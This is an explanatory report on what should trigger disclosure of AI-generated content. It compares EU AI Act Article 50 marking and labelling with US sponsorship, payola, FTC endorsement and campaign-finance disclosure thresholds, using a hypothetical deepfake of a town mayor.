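# Which contexts and audience sizes should trigger disclosure of AI-generated content

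## What is an AI disclosure rule, and what can trigger it?

An AI disclosure rule requires someone to tell an audience, or record in a file, that AI made or altered a piece of content. Governments write such rules into law, as the European Union did in Article 50 of its AI Act, and social media platforms write them into their terms of use. Older disclosure rules require broadcasters in many countries to announce that someone paid for a programme, and often require political advertisers to name a sponsor. Each of these rules applies only under a certain condition, called its disclosure trigger. The trigger may be a payment, a subject, a date (say, in the weeks before an election), the size of an audience, or a property of the content, such as looking real.

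Suppose an AI-generated video shows a town's mayor announcing the closure of the public swimming pool, which the mayor never did. Someone sends it to a family group chat as a joke, a private person with 200 followers posts it on a public account, a rival's campaign buys advertising slots for it, and a local news site puts it at the top of a story. Hardly anyone would want the law to require the sender in the family chat to disclose that AI made the video, and the campaign's failure to disclose it would be hard to defend. The public account is harder to judge, because a post by a person with 200 followers can still get two million views. "Reach" can mean the number of people reached by a speaker, a single item, a platform or an AI tool, and whether the public account should have to disclose depends heavily on which number a rule counts.

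### The five parts of a rule

Labelling does not run by itself, as Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points out. Someone has to decide what counts as synthetic, who applies the label, how to word it and where to put it. An earlier paper, *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024), split the subject into who, what, when, where, why and how. Its list of questions runs past a hundred, and one of them is how anyone could know that a use of AI had gone undisclosed. Five parts are enough to compare most rules:

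1. Who must disclose. For the mayor video this could be the company behind the AI tool, the person who typed the prompt, the campaign that paid, or the platform that shows the clip.
2. What content the rule covers. It could be all AI output, or only realistic video, or only text on certain subjects.
3. What triggers the duty. Payment would catch the campaign alone, while a threshold of 100,000 views might catch the private person too.
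4. What form the notice takes. A caption, a spoken announcement and hidden data in the file are all in use.
5. Who enforces it. A regulator can fine, and a platform can add a label itself or take the video down.

A rule can fail in one part even if the other four are sound. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* draws on case studies from organisations that build or distribute synthetic media. One social media platform reported that many creators did not know they had used AI editing that would require a label. A rule that relies on uploaders to declare their use of AI will miss these people, even if they are honest and the penalty is heavy.

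Platforms differ on whether users must disclose AI-generated content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms that require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) counted 18 platforms with principles on disclosure or labelling. It also found four, including X and Pinterest, that don't require users to disclose and instead describe how they detect and label the content themselves.

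### Who paid, how it was made, whether it may mislead

A label under the mayor video could read "Paid for by Citizens for Change", "Made with AI", or "This video may mislead you". Sponsorship law covers the first kind of message. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels like the second, which explain how someone made the content, from harm-based labels like the third, which warn that the content could mislead.

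Any of these messages can be true while the others are false. A newspaper may illustrate an accurate article on flood defences with an AI image of a flooded street. The label "Made with AI" is correct, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a warning about the article. Someone may post a genuine photograph of the empty pool, taken during winter repairs, with the false claim that the mayor has closed it permanently. The post is misleading, but it shouldn't have an AI label. The mayor's office might also pay to promote an AI-voiced translation of a real speech, which would be paid, AI-made and accurate.

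Audiences do not always keep these messages apart. Partnership on AI reports that many people read a neutral description of technique as a verdict of "true" or "false". Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people and found signs that they relied too heavily on labels when judging claims. In response, labels could say more. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that they should signal whether a change matters to audiences as well as describe it technically. But a person or system has to judge whether something may mislead, whereas a fact about production can sometimes be read from the file. In a dispute between the mayor and a rival, neither the town hall nor the platform is an obvious judge.

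### Marks and labels under Article 50

The EU's AI Act requires different kinds of notice from providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 50* page carries the current text, as amended in July 2026. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. Providers must mark their systems' output with a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a viewer does not notice. This is called a machine-readable mark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional activity. Deployers must add a visible label, which a person can see or hear without any tool, to deep fakes and to some text on matters of public interest.

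| Part of the rule | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Provider | Deployer |
| Content | Synthetic audio, image, video and text | Deep fakes; text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
| Trigger | Generation or alteration by AI, beyond standard editing | Use outside purely personal activity; for text, also publication without human review or without anyone holding editorial responsibility |
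| Form | Watermark, metadata or similar, with a means of detection | A notice that people perceive unaided, at first exposure at the latest |
| Enforcer | National market surveillance authorities, the EU's AI Office, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies | The same bodies, within their own remits |

A watermark can provide evidence that an AI model helped produce a text. A language model picks each next word from a list of candidates, using a random number to choose when several would work equally well. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. The watermark changes the source of the randomness, so that a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long run of choices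 matches it, and so estimate how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took part. This works less well on short passages and strictly factual sentences, which offer few free choices, and a complete rewrite removes the pattern. A positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and it does not identify the user.

The company adds a signed note to the metadata of images and some other files, following C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. Höltervennhoff and colleagues observe that taking a screenshot is enough to remove the note.

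So viewers learn nothing from the mark on the mayor video unless they use software to detect it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) therefore conclude that deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to meet their own labelling duty. For the mark itself, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person who wants to verify an item consults the detector. Most people scrolling past a video will never check it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge expects providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

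The labelling duty applies to "deep fakes", which EU law defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles something existing and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and does not require the maker to intend to deceive. The setting and the foreseeable audience both matter. An AI video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech to an audience is a deep fake, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Colour correction and the removal of a passer-by from the background usually do not count either. Content needs this label only if it could mislead, but the label gives only the process message, so viewers of the mayor video learn that AI made it but not that the pool is staying open.

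Article 50 treats the four settings differently. The family chat is personal use, so the labelling duty does not cover it. On the Commission's reading, the duty also does not cover a deep fake that a private person makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media, though the platform's own rules may still require a label. The campaign must label its advertisement if it controlled the use of AI. If it commissioned an agency and let the agency choose the method, the agency is the deployer and must label the advertisement. A news site must label a video it made. If it only shows someone else's video, it is not a deployer, although other law or professional codes may still require it to add a label. In all these cases, the provider of the AI tool must mark the file.

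Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed only the marking requirement, giving providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to adapt without disrupting the market. Deep fakes from before 2 August don't need a label, but an AI-written text from before that date needs one if it falls within the rule and its publisher releases it later.

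The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. The 7% maximum that some coverage gives for missing marks applies instead to breaches of a ban on AI-made intimate images without consent, which also took effect on 2 December, as 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) explains. According to the same report, Poland's AI office, at work since 28 October, is the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, and common technical standards for marking are still being prepared. Regulators can therefore already fine providers over marking before those standards exist.

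The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills part of that gap. It has separate sections on marks and labels, and includes an optional EU icon in three variants. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

### What disclosure is for and what it costs

The Commission's stated purposes begin with preventing deception, including impersonation, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. Labels are least effective against the people legislators worry about most. Partnership on AI concedes that disclosure is useful for actors in good faith, while others will remove it or alter their models to avoid it. The duty still gives a regulator a rule to enforce against an identifiable, funded campaign.

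A second aim is to help people judge sources and decide what to read or watch, even when nobody has lied. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make messages less persuasive, but acknowledges that disclosure may still help people make informed choices about content or curb the spread of AI-generated material. For example, someone who prefers human writing can use a label to choose what to read, even if the label doesn't change how much a message persuades them.

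Accountability is a separate aim, and neither a watermark nor the words "made with AI" shows who is responsible for the content. The guidelines address this through an exemption: AI text on a matter of public interest may go without a label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. In that case, the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or office-holder should be easy to find. A freelance journalist who writes under a pseudonym about the mayor's contracts would in effect have to choose between labeling AI text and giving up anonymity. Sponsorship notices reduce anonymity further, because all they do is name the payer.

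Disclosure rules also burden speakers. Deployers have to judge, case by case, whether a clip resembles something real and whether its likely audience would take it for authentic, which is harder for a swimming club with one publicity volunteer than for a party headquarters. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a related worry about watermarks, warning that communications staff who use Claude only to tidy, translate or format a press release could stamp human work with an AI signature. Anthropic's explanation, published two days later, partly eases that worry. Proofreading leaves so few of the model's words that the watermark may not be detected, but a translation carries it in full because the model picks every word.

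In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were also more hesitant to believe true claims when a labelled AI image accompanied them. Platforms also mislabel content. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but carried a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and carried none. Those warnings were about the videos' subject, and error rates for AI labels may differ, but wrongly labelling a real recording of the mayor as AI-generated would give the mayor an excuse to deny it.

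Finally, broad disclosure rules use up viewers' attention. One organisation told Partnership on AI that most AI-edited content on a social media platform had only cosmetic or artistic changes, and some platforms said they would rather apply too many labels than too few. Viewers then see the same label on a picture with smoothed skin as on an invented announcement. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, rejects mandatory labelling altogether, arguing that most AI output is harmless and that policymakers should build trust in digital content as a whole. This objection is much stronger against a rule triggered by any use of AI than against one limited to realistic footage of events that never happened.

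## What do sponsorship rules show about when to disclose?

American law has required radio stations to name their sponsors since 1927, and the basic trigger has always been payment. Congress took the idea from postal law. Some newspaper and magazine publishers sold space for advertisements that looked like articles, and the Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 required them to mark these "advertisement" to keep their heavily subsidised postage rates. Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004), in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, trace the requirement from there to section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927. Under that section, a station that received money, services or anything else of value for broadcasting something had to announce, during the broadcast, who had paid for it or supplied it. The Communications Act of 1934 kept this wording almost unchanged as section 317 and created the Federal Communications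 Commission (FCC), which enforces it.

Section 317 has no audience threshold. A station heard only in one corner of North Dakota must make the same announcement as a national network, and a paid song requires one whether it airs at four in the morning or at noon. But the duty falls on broadcast stations, which address the public by design, so Congress partly settled the question of reach when it chose the medium. For a rule on social media, the choice of medium would not settle that question.

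For more than a decade the rule hardly mattered. Companies that paid for radio shows wanted listeners to know it, and often put their names in the programme's title. The FCC's annual reports up to 1944 record only three complaints under section 317, all from 1939–40. Groups promoting ideas had more to gain from hiding their role. The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, supplied programmes that some stations aired without naming the source. Listeners to other programmes heard only that a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League" had provided them. Viewers of the video of the mayor and the swimming pool would learn about as little from the label "Paid for by Citizens for Change".

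### Obvious sponsors and political matter

The FCC issued its first detailed sponsorship rules in December 1944, after an election campaign in which some stations had aired party advertisements simply as "political announcements". Much of their substance survives in 47 CFR 73.1212, *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (FCC, 2021), which treats soap commercials very differently from political films.

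| Matter broadcast | What the station must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for a product or service | The name of the company or product, if that makes the sponsorship clear | Once |
| Political matter, or discussion of a controversial issue of public importance | The true payer or supplier, even if it only gave the station free material as an inducement; for an organisation, also a list of its leaders, open to public inspection | At the beginning and end, or once if the broadcast lasts five minutes or less |
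| Programmes that a foreign government supplies under a lease of airtime | The government body and the country, in prescribed words | At the beginning and end, and at least hourly in programmes longer than an hour |

The first row means that an ordinary commercial needs no separate notice. The FCC originally wanted every sponsor announced with the words "paid for or furnished by", but broadcasters and advertising agencies objected that this was redundant when the sponsor's name appeared throughout the programme. Similarly, the video of a sphinx over the Eiffel Tower does not need the EU's deep fake label because viewers can already tell it is fake.

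Sponsorship rules are stricter for political material because the payer often prefers to stay hidden. If an agent books the airtime, the station must name the agent's client if it knows who the client is or could find out with reasonable diligence. Television advertisements about candidates must also show the sponsor's name for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height.

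In the 1950s, the FCC applied the political rules to films about a labour dispute. The manufacturers' association had paid a Washington television station to prepare hour-long daily summaries of Senate hearings on a strike at Kohler, a plumbing company. The association offered the films to other stations for $475, and when they declined, it gave the films away. The FCC decided that a free film was a form of payment and that stations should have found out where it came from, even stations in North Dakota that had only relayed another station's feed. Its decisions covered at least 28 stations, but it found no wilful violation and only noted the matter in their files. The testimony was genuine, but viewers did not know that a business lobby with a side in the dispute had paid for the summaries.

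Stations can find it hard to establish whether a foreign government is behind a programme. In 2021 the FCC told them to check their clients against two government databases. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2022 because the statute requires stations to obtain information only from their employees and the people they deal with directly. Yale Journal on Regulation's *NAB v. FCC* criticises the decision, arguing that Congress wrote this limit with bribed disc jockeys in mind and that a front for a foreign government will lie when a station asks. A revised duty to inquire took effect for new and renewed leases on 7 June 2026, according to the FCC (2026). The agency suspended the detailed checks for advertisements and paid public service announcements, partly because it had no evidence that foreign governments were buying them.

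### Payola and the free record

Payola is a secret payment to get something promoted, typically a record on the radio. Congressional hearings in 1959 and 1960 showed how common it was. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, 335 disc jockeys admitted to receiving a total of over $263,000, or roughly $800 each. It also happened on television, where a department store paid $10,000 to the producer of the quiz show *The $64,000 Question* to have one of its employees appear as a contestant and mention the store.

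The FCC overreacted in March 1960 when it announced that stations would have to disclose free records and free props, which would have affected nearly every music station in the country. Broadcasters complained that disclosures would interrupt the music and clutter the screen. The agency received about 500 comments. When five commissioners appeared at an industry convention in April, they gave four different interpretations of the notice.

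Congress overruled them later that year. Under the amended section 317, goods supplied free or almost free for use in a broadcast do not count as payment unless the supplier gets a mention beyond what using the goods reasonably requires. The House committee gave 27 examples of how the rule applies, and the FCC added nine more in 1963. A record company can give a station one copy of a song without an announcement, but many copies may count as payment. A game show host can describe the brand and capacity of a refrigerator offered as a prize, but must disclose the arrangement if the host also urges viewers to buy one. Close-ups of a pianist's hands can show the piano maker's ordinary nameplate without an announcement, but the station must make one if the nameplate was enlarged for the occasion.

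In Kielbowicz and Lawson's reading of these examples, whether a station must disclose depends on how much it received and how extensive the promotion was. If both are high the station must disclose, if both are low it need not, and mixed cases need a closer look. Disclosure still depended on payment, but trivial payments no longer required it. The exception for standard editing in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly excludes minor uses of AI. Industry lawyers helped write the American exemption, though, so it protected the industry's established practices as well as sparing audiences from trivial disclosures.

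The 1960 amendments also required people further up the production chain to report payments, so that the station would know about them. A year later, the FCC proposed going beyond payments and requiring stations to announce when they, their owners or their staff had a financial interest in something they promoted on air. Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand*, had held stakes in music companies whose songs the show played, so he had a financial reason to play them even if no one bribed him. Broadcasters asked whether a station that aired a comedian's telephone routine would have to disclose that its janitor owned 50 shares of AT&T. They also argued that they would have to keep track of every employee's investments, and the FCC never adopted the rule. The conflict of interest was real, but a station can check what it has been paid far more easily than it can check all its staff's financial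 interests.

### When the FTC requires endorsers to disclose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another American agency, covers bloggers and customers who praise products online, whom Section 317 does not cover. Its Endorsement Guides explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. Under the current Guides (FTC, 2025), a material connection is a tie between an endorser and a seller that could change how the audience weighs the endorsement, such as a payment, a free product, a job, a family relationship or a chance to win a prize. The endorser must disclose the connection if a "significant minority" of the audience does not understand or expect it. The Guides do not define "significant minority" as a percentage or set a minimum number of followers.

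The need for disclosure therefore depends more on what the audience expects than on how much the endorser is paid. A film star who praises a food in a television commercial can receive $1 million without disclosing it, because viewers assume that stars get paid for commercials. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show must disclose a contract with it, because viewers may think the praise is spontaneous. A podcast host who reads out an obvious commercial doesn't have to disclose the payment separately, but the same host may still have to disclose the tie in a social media post about the same product.

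A large following can weaken the case for disclosure. The Fashion Law's *From Influencer Brands to TikTok* reproduces the FTC's answer about a celebrity who has millions of followers and is known for charging advertisers. Whether the celebrity must disclose depends on how many readers understand that a particular post is an advertisement. Knowing that the celebrity does paid work in general may not be enough. Because it is hard to tell what readers realise, the FTC recommends disclosing anyway.

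The notice must also be "clear and conspicuous", which online means unavoidable, according to the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). A line in the talk show's closing credits would not be enough. If the clinic reposts the tennis player's message and the original notice is no longer clearly visible, the clinic must add its own.

### A free mixer and 800 followers

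Suppose someone posts baking videos to 800 followers. A manufacturer sends the baker a $400 mixer, asks for nothing in return, but hopes for a mention. The baker likes the mixer and recommends it in a video.

The free mixer is a connection even though the company made no demands. It is probably material, because viewers may trust praise less when it follows a $400 gift, whereas a free sachet of yeast might be too trivial to matter. Disclosure then depends on whether viewers expect the connection. If 100 of the 800 probably assume that the baker bought the mixer, the baker would be unwise to rely on that being too few to require disclosure. In the FTC's own example of a woodworker who receives a free lathe, disclosure also depends on what viewers expect, and the example doesn't specify the size of the woodworker's following.

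If a baker promotes a free mixer, saying "The manufacturer gave me this mixer" would be enough disclosure, as long as viewers can't miss it. If the company also paid the baker $50, the same words would mislead, because they suggest that the mixer was all the baker got. The manufacturer has duties too. When it sends the mixer, it should tell the baker to disclose the gift, and it should have reasonable procedures for checking that the baker does. But the FTC tells influencers not to rely on others to make the disclosure for them.

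If the baker had instead bought the mixer at full price and had no tie to the company, the baker would not have to disclose anything, even in a video that reached two million people. The number of followers matters only as a clue to what the audience knows. When the mixer is a gift, eight close friends who watched the baker unpack it would need no notice, but 800 strangers probably would.

### How well the rules hold up

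Enforcement against broadcasters has been rare. GAO's *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013), an audit for members of Congress, found that the FCC opened 369 sponsorship cases from 2000 to 2011 and took enforcement action in 22 of them. Those 22 cases took between ten months and more than five years. In many cases the FCC never told the broadcaster how an investigation had ended, so stations could not tell whether they needed to change their practices.

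The small number of cases could mean that most stations obey the rule, or that most hidden payments go undetected. The FCC relies heavily on complaints from the public, but listeners can't tell from hearing a song that a record company paid the station to play it. Hidden use of AI poses the same problem, and may be harder to detect because it doesn't have to involve a second person who could reveal it, as a payment does.

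Payola has not disappeared either. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) announced a settlement with iHeartMedia, the largest owner of radio stations in the United States. It had investigated the company's compliance with the payola rules, including whether artists had to play its shows for little or no pay in return for airtime. iHeartMedia agreed to appoint a compliance officer, report regularly to the FCC and run a whistleblower hotline. Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Settles With iHeart Over "Payola" Charges* quotes the agency's reasons, including protecting honest broadcasters and sponsors from competitors who don't disclose. That purpose does not depend on whether listeners notice the disclosure.

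An online disclosure can be present but inadequate. Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025) describes decisions by the NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body in the United States. In a case about dietary supplements, the NAD found TikTok's built-in tag "creator earns commission" inadequate under the FTC's Guides. In another, a company had not directly paid a doctor for appearing in its posts, but the NAD still wanted their unusually close working relationship disclosed. A platform that offers only a standard button may therefore leave its users in breach of the rules, and the button cannot describe every kind of relationship with a company.

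Kielbowicz and Lawson doubt that many viewers pay much attention to brief on-screen sponsorship credits, but this is the historians' impression, and they did not measure it. They also point out that the rules aimed only to tell people when someone was trying to persuade them and who it was, not to reduce commercial influence.

### Is using AI like taking a payment?

The obvious objection to comparing AI use with sponsorship is that AI use, unlike payment, reveals only a method and not a motive. In an example from the FTC, a travel reviewer praises a hotel after staying there free for several days. The review may be accurate, but readers have a reason to discount it. Learning that the reviewer used AI to translate the review gives them no such reason. An AI label also doesn't identify anyone whose interests the audience could take into account.

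Defenders of the comparison can reply that both notices correct a false assumption. In 1960 the FCC considered stations that had promoted places and events in exchange for free travel, and wrote that the public "may reasonably believe" the station had thought the subject worth the expense. The free travel made that belief false even if the coverage was accurate. Someone watching the mayor announce the pool's closure likewise assumes that a camera recorded the mayor, which is false if the video was made with AI. Sponsorship law has never limited disclosure to untrue broadcasts, as the genuine testimony in the Kohler films shows. So it would be a mistake to reject an AI label because it can't show whether a video is accurate.

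But this reply works only where the audience relies on the assumption. The FTC's test can be adapted to identify these cases as those where a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect AI and would weigh the content differently if they knew about it. The mayor video easily meets this test, because it is evidence only if the mayor really spoke. An argument for closing the pool is different, since readers can judge its reasons whether a person or AI wrote them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports that labeled messages were just as persuasive, which fits this distinction. Readers may still want to know for other reasons that AI wrote an argument, but the analogy with endorsements does little to support a duty to disclose it.

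The mayor video would need a notice even if people came to expect AI everywhere, as they expect film stars to get paid for commercials. The FTC's answer about the celebrity applies here too, since a viewer who knows that many videos are AI-generated still doesn't know whether this one is. A video with an obviously animated mayor would need no notice, because it would resemble the podcast commercial.

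AI use is harder to prove than sponsorship, which weakens the comparison. A payment usually has a date, an amount and another party, while someone can use AI alone and to any degree, from fixing one sentence to inventing a whole speech. The FCC's failed proposal on financial interests suggests that a disclosure rule is hard to defend when people cannot tell what triggers it. A rule can avoid part of this difficulty by basing the trigger on the finished video, such as whether it realistically shows the mayor saying something they never said.

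The older rules also had legal foundations that a general AI rule would lack. In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld the labelling requirement for newspapers because it was a condition of subsidised postage, and publishers who refused could still use the mail at the ordinary rate. Broadcasters use public airwaves under licence, and the FTC's Guides concern people who help to sell something. A private person who posts the mayor video as a joke has no subsidy or licence and is selling nothing, so these precedents offer little support for requiring a label. They offer much more support for a rule that covers the campaign, which bought advertising slots to show a speech that never took place.

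## What do political advertising rules show about audience size, money and timing?

Sponsorship law sets no minimum audience, but American campaign law has thresholds for how many people a message could reach, how much it cost and how soon people will vote. Most of these thresholds apply to "electioneering communications", a category Congress created in 2002 for broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election.

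Until then, an advertiser who attacked a candidate without writing "vote against" could often avoid the rules. Congress therefore chose a test that advertisers could apply using dates and a population figure, so nobody had to judge what the advertisement meant. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, issued detailed rules later the same year.

### Two advertisements and the 50,000-person test

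The U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title sets four conditions for an electioneering communication:

1. It goes out by broadcast, cable or satellite.
2. It refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office. A photograph is enough, and so is a phrase like "your Congressman".
3. It runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary.
4. If the candidate is running for the House or the Senate, at least 50,000 people in the district or state can receive it.

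Suppose the mayor in the swimming pool video is running for the House of Representatives. (The federal test would not apply to a mayoral race, because mayor is not a federal office.) Twenty days before the general election, a local property developer spends $12,000 to show the video on a cable system. The video never mentions voting. It meets the first three conditions, so whether the federal test applies depends on the audience.

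The FEC's regulation, the eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, counts the people who can receive a video, whether or not they watch it. For a cable system, the advertiser multiplies the number of subscribers in the district by the average household size. If the system has 15,000 subscribers there and the average household has 2.5 people, 37,500 people can receive the video, and the developer owes no notice under this rule. With 20,000 subscribers, the figure would be exactly 50,000, and the rule would apply.

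Suppose a trade association spends $90,000 on a television advertisement criticising a Senate candidate, and stations covering three million of the state's residents show it 50 days before the general election. This advertisement meets all four conditions. It must name the association and say whether a candidate authorised it, and the FEC's *Making electioneering communications* adds that the spoken part of the notice must run in full however short the advertisement is. The association must also report to the FEC within 24 hours after its spending for the year, including signed contracts, passes $10,000. The report must name whoever controls the association, and the statute also requires it to list contributors of $1,000 or more.

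The notice and the report have different triggers. If the association had spent only $9,000 that year, its advertisement would still have needed the notice, but the association would not have had to file a report. If the advertisement had run 61 days before the election, this rule would have required neither.

The 50,000-person test counts the people in one electorate who can receive a channel. A station whose signal covers 700,000 people in the district meets the threshold even when only 900 are watching. This is a crude measure of influence, but the advertiser can know before an advertisement runs whether it meets the test. The FCC's published coverage figures are a complete defence if they show that fewer than 50,000 people can receive the signal. Where the FCC has no figure, the advertiser can rely on a written statement from the station. Nobody could give a private person with 200 followers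 a similar assurance about how many people will see a post.

### Late money, bulk e-mail and bumper stickers

Other federal rules depend on the amount spent or the number of copies. In the table, "independent" spending is money spent to urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

| What the rule counts | Line | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| People in the district or state who can receive a broadcast | 50,000 | Notice naming the payer |
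| A year's spending on such broadcasts | Over $10,000 | Report within 24 hours |
| A year's independent spending by anyone except a political committee | Over $250 | Statement to the FEC |
| Independent spending on an election, up to the 20th day before it | $10,000 | Report within 48 hours |
| Independent spending on an election after the 20th day | $1,000 | Report within 24 hours |
| Substantially similar e-mails from a political committee | Over 500 | Notice naming the payer |

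In the last 20 days before an election, the reporting threshold drops to a tenth of its earlier level and the deadline halves. It makes sense for the rule to tighten as the election approaches, because a report that arrives after the vote can't help anyone decide how to vote. The same reasoning applies to AI-generated videos, since a candidate who has time to answer a fake that appears in June may have none to answer one that appears on the eve of the election.

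The e-mail threshold applies only to political committees, which include most groups that take in more than $1,000 in contributions, according to the eCFR. The same regulations define mass mailings and telephone banks separately, so volume matters for letters and calls too. A committee's public website needs a notice however few people visit it, because that rule depends on who is speaking.

The eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* also exempts cases where a notice would be impractical. Bumper stickers, pins, buttons and pens need no notice if it cannot conveniently fit, and neither do skywriting, water towers and clothing. If the full notice would fill more than 25% of a small online advertisement, the advertiser may shorten it, but must still name the payer and let viewers reach the rest with a single action, such as a click. An AI label is usually shorter than a payer's name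 and address, so lack of space is a weaker reason for omitting it.

In 2002 the FEC excluded the internet from its definition of "public communication". According to the FEC, a federal court found in 2004 that Congress had meant to cover all forms of general public political advertising. The current rule covers online messages that someone places or promotes for a fee on another person's website, app or advertising platform. Whoever pays must add the notice, even if someone else made the message. For example, if a private person posts a video urging people to vote against the mayor, and a supporter of the mayor's rival pays to promote it, the supporter has to add the notice.

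Even a paid post falls under the online rule only if it expressly urges a vote or asks for contributions, unless the payer is a political committee. The developer could pay to promote the pool video to the whole district on the day before the election without identifying itself, because the video doesn't mention voting. Online advertisers can still avoid disclosure by leaving out certain words, a problem Congress solved for television.

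### Campaigns, leafleters and small groups

In the United States, any disclosure rule for political advertising must comply with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court accepted campaign disclosure in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), but required a "substantial relation" between the information the government demands and an important public interest, a test called exacting scrutiny. The interests it recognised included informing voters, deterring corruption and enforcing limits on campaign money. *Citizens United* (2010) allowed corporations to spend on elections, but the Court still upheld disclosure because it may burden speakers but does not stop anyone from speaking.

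*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) reached the opposite result. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a local school tax, and Ohio fined her because some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" instead of with her name. The Court sided with McIntyre, citing "a respected tradition of anonymity in the advocacy of political causes". Anonymity protects people from harassment and makes readers judge an argument on its merits. Supporters of disclosure answer that knowing who is behind an argument is part of judging it, particularly when the speaker stands to gain.

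The decisions are consistent if the case for disclosure grows with money and organisation. Two rulings from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, apply that idea to small groups in Colorado. In *Sampson v. Buescher* (2010), a few neighbours had opposed their area's annexation by a nearby town, and the court found that complying with the state's reporting rules cost too much relative to the small sums they had raised. In *Coalition for Secular Government v. Williams* (2016), it reached a similar result for a tiny non-profit that planned to spend a few thousand dollars on a policy paper about a ballot measure. The public learns little from a report about such sums, while the paperwork can cost a small group about as much as its campaign. The court did not set a dollar amount below which disclosure is always too burdensome.

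These cases apply only partly to AI labels. A leafleter today could add "Made with AI" and stay anonymous. The label also takes seconds to write, whereas the Colorado groups had to register and file reports. The objection to compelled speech still applies, since American courts protect people from having to state facts as well as opinions. That objection is already part of lawsuits over state laws on AI in campaign material.

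### Maryland's duty on websites

The American rules described so far all put the duty on the person who speaks or pays. In 2018, after Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, Maryland passed a law that also put a duty on websites that carried political advertisements. It applied to any website, app, search engine or advertising network that took money for such advertisements and had at least 100,000 unique monthly visitors in the United States. Within 48 hours of a sale, the site had to publish the price and the identities of the buyer and the people who controlled the buyer. It also had to keep records for state inspectors, including a copy of the advertisement, a description of its audience and the number of times it was shown.

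The Washington Post and other news publishers sued, and the Fourth Circuit ruled for them in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019). The court reasoned mainly that candidates will accept some paperwork to advertise because they want to win, while websites carry ads for revenue and can replace a political ad with a commercial one. It wrote that many sites would conclude "Why bother?" if only political ads brought record-keeping and the risk of penalties.

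The court had the example of Google, which had already stopped taking state and local election advertisements in Maryland. A candidate for the state legislature said this had hurt his campaign. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019), Google and Facebook had also stopped taking political advertisements in Washington State.

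The blog called the 100,000-visitor threshold arbitrary, and the court objected that it treated *The Cecil Whig*, a local newspaper, the same as Facebook. Most of the foreign interference had been on social media sites with millions of visitors, and Maryland could not point to one foreign-funded political advertisement on a news site. The state conceded that Russian influence had come "primarily through unpaid posts", which its law did not cover. The law also missed most of the paid Russian advertisements, which stirred up anger over subjects like race and gun rights without mentioning a candidate or ballot question.

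The ruling upheld only a preliminary order protecting these publishers, and the court expressly declined to discuss social media at large. The court said that states need not always distinguish platforms by size, but it wanted evidence connecting the size threshold to the harm. It also thought Maryland could get much of the same information from ad buyers. Maryland had pointed to broadcasters' duties, but the court replied that broadcasters, unlike websites, use scarce public frequencies.

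Maryland Appellate Blog's *Breaking News the Sky Is Falling* (2020) disputes the result, calling it dubious that publishing a buyer's name and price takes away editorial control or unacceptably burdens the press. This objection is somewhat persuasive for large newspapers, which already know who bought an advertisement and for how much. But the law also covered county newspapers that sell only a handful of political advertisements a year, and for them the objection is less persuasive.

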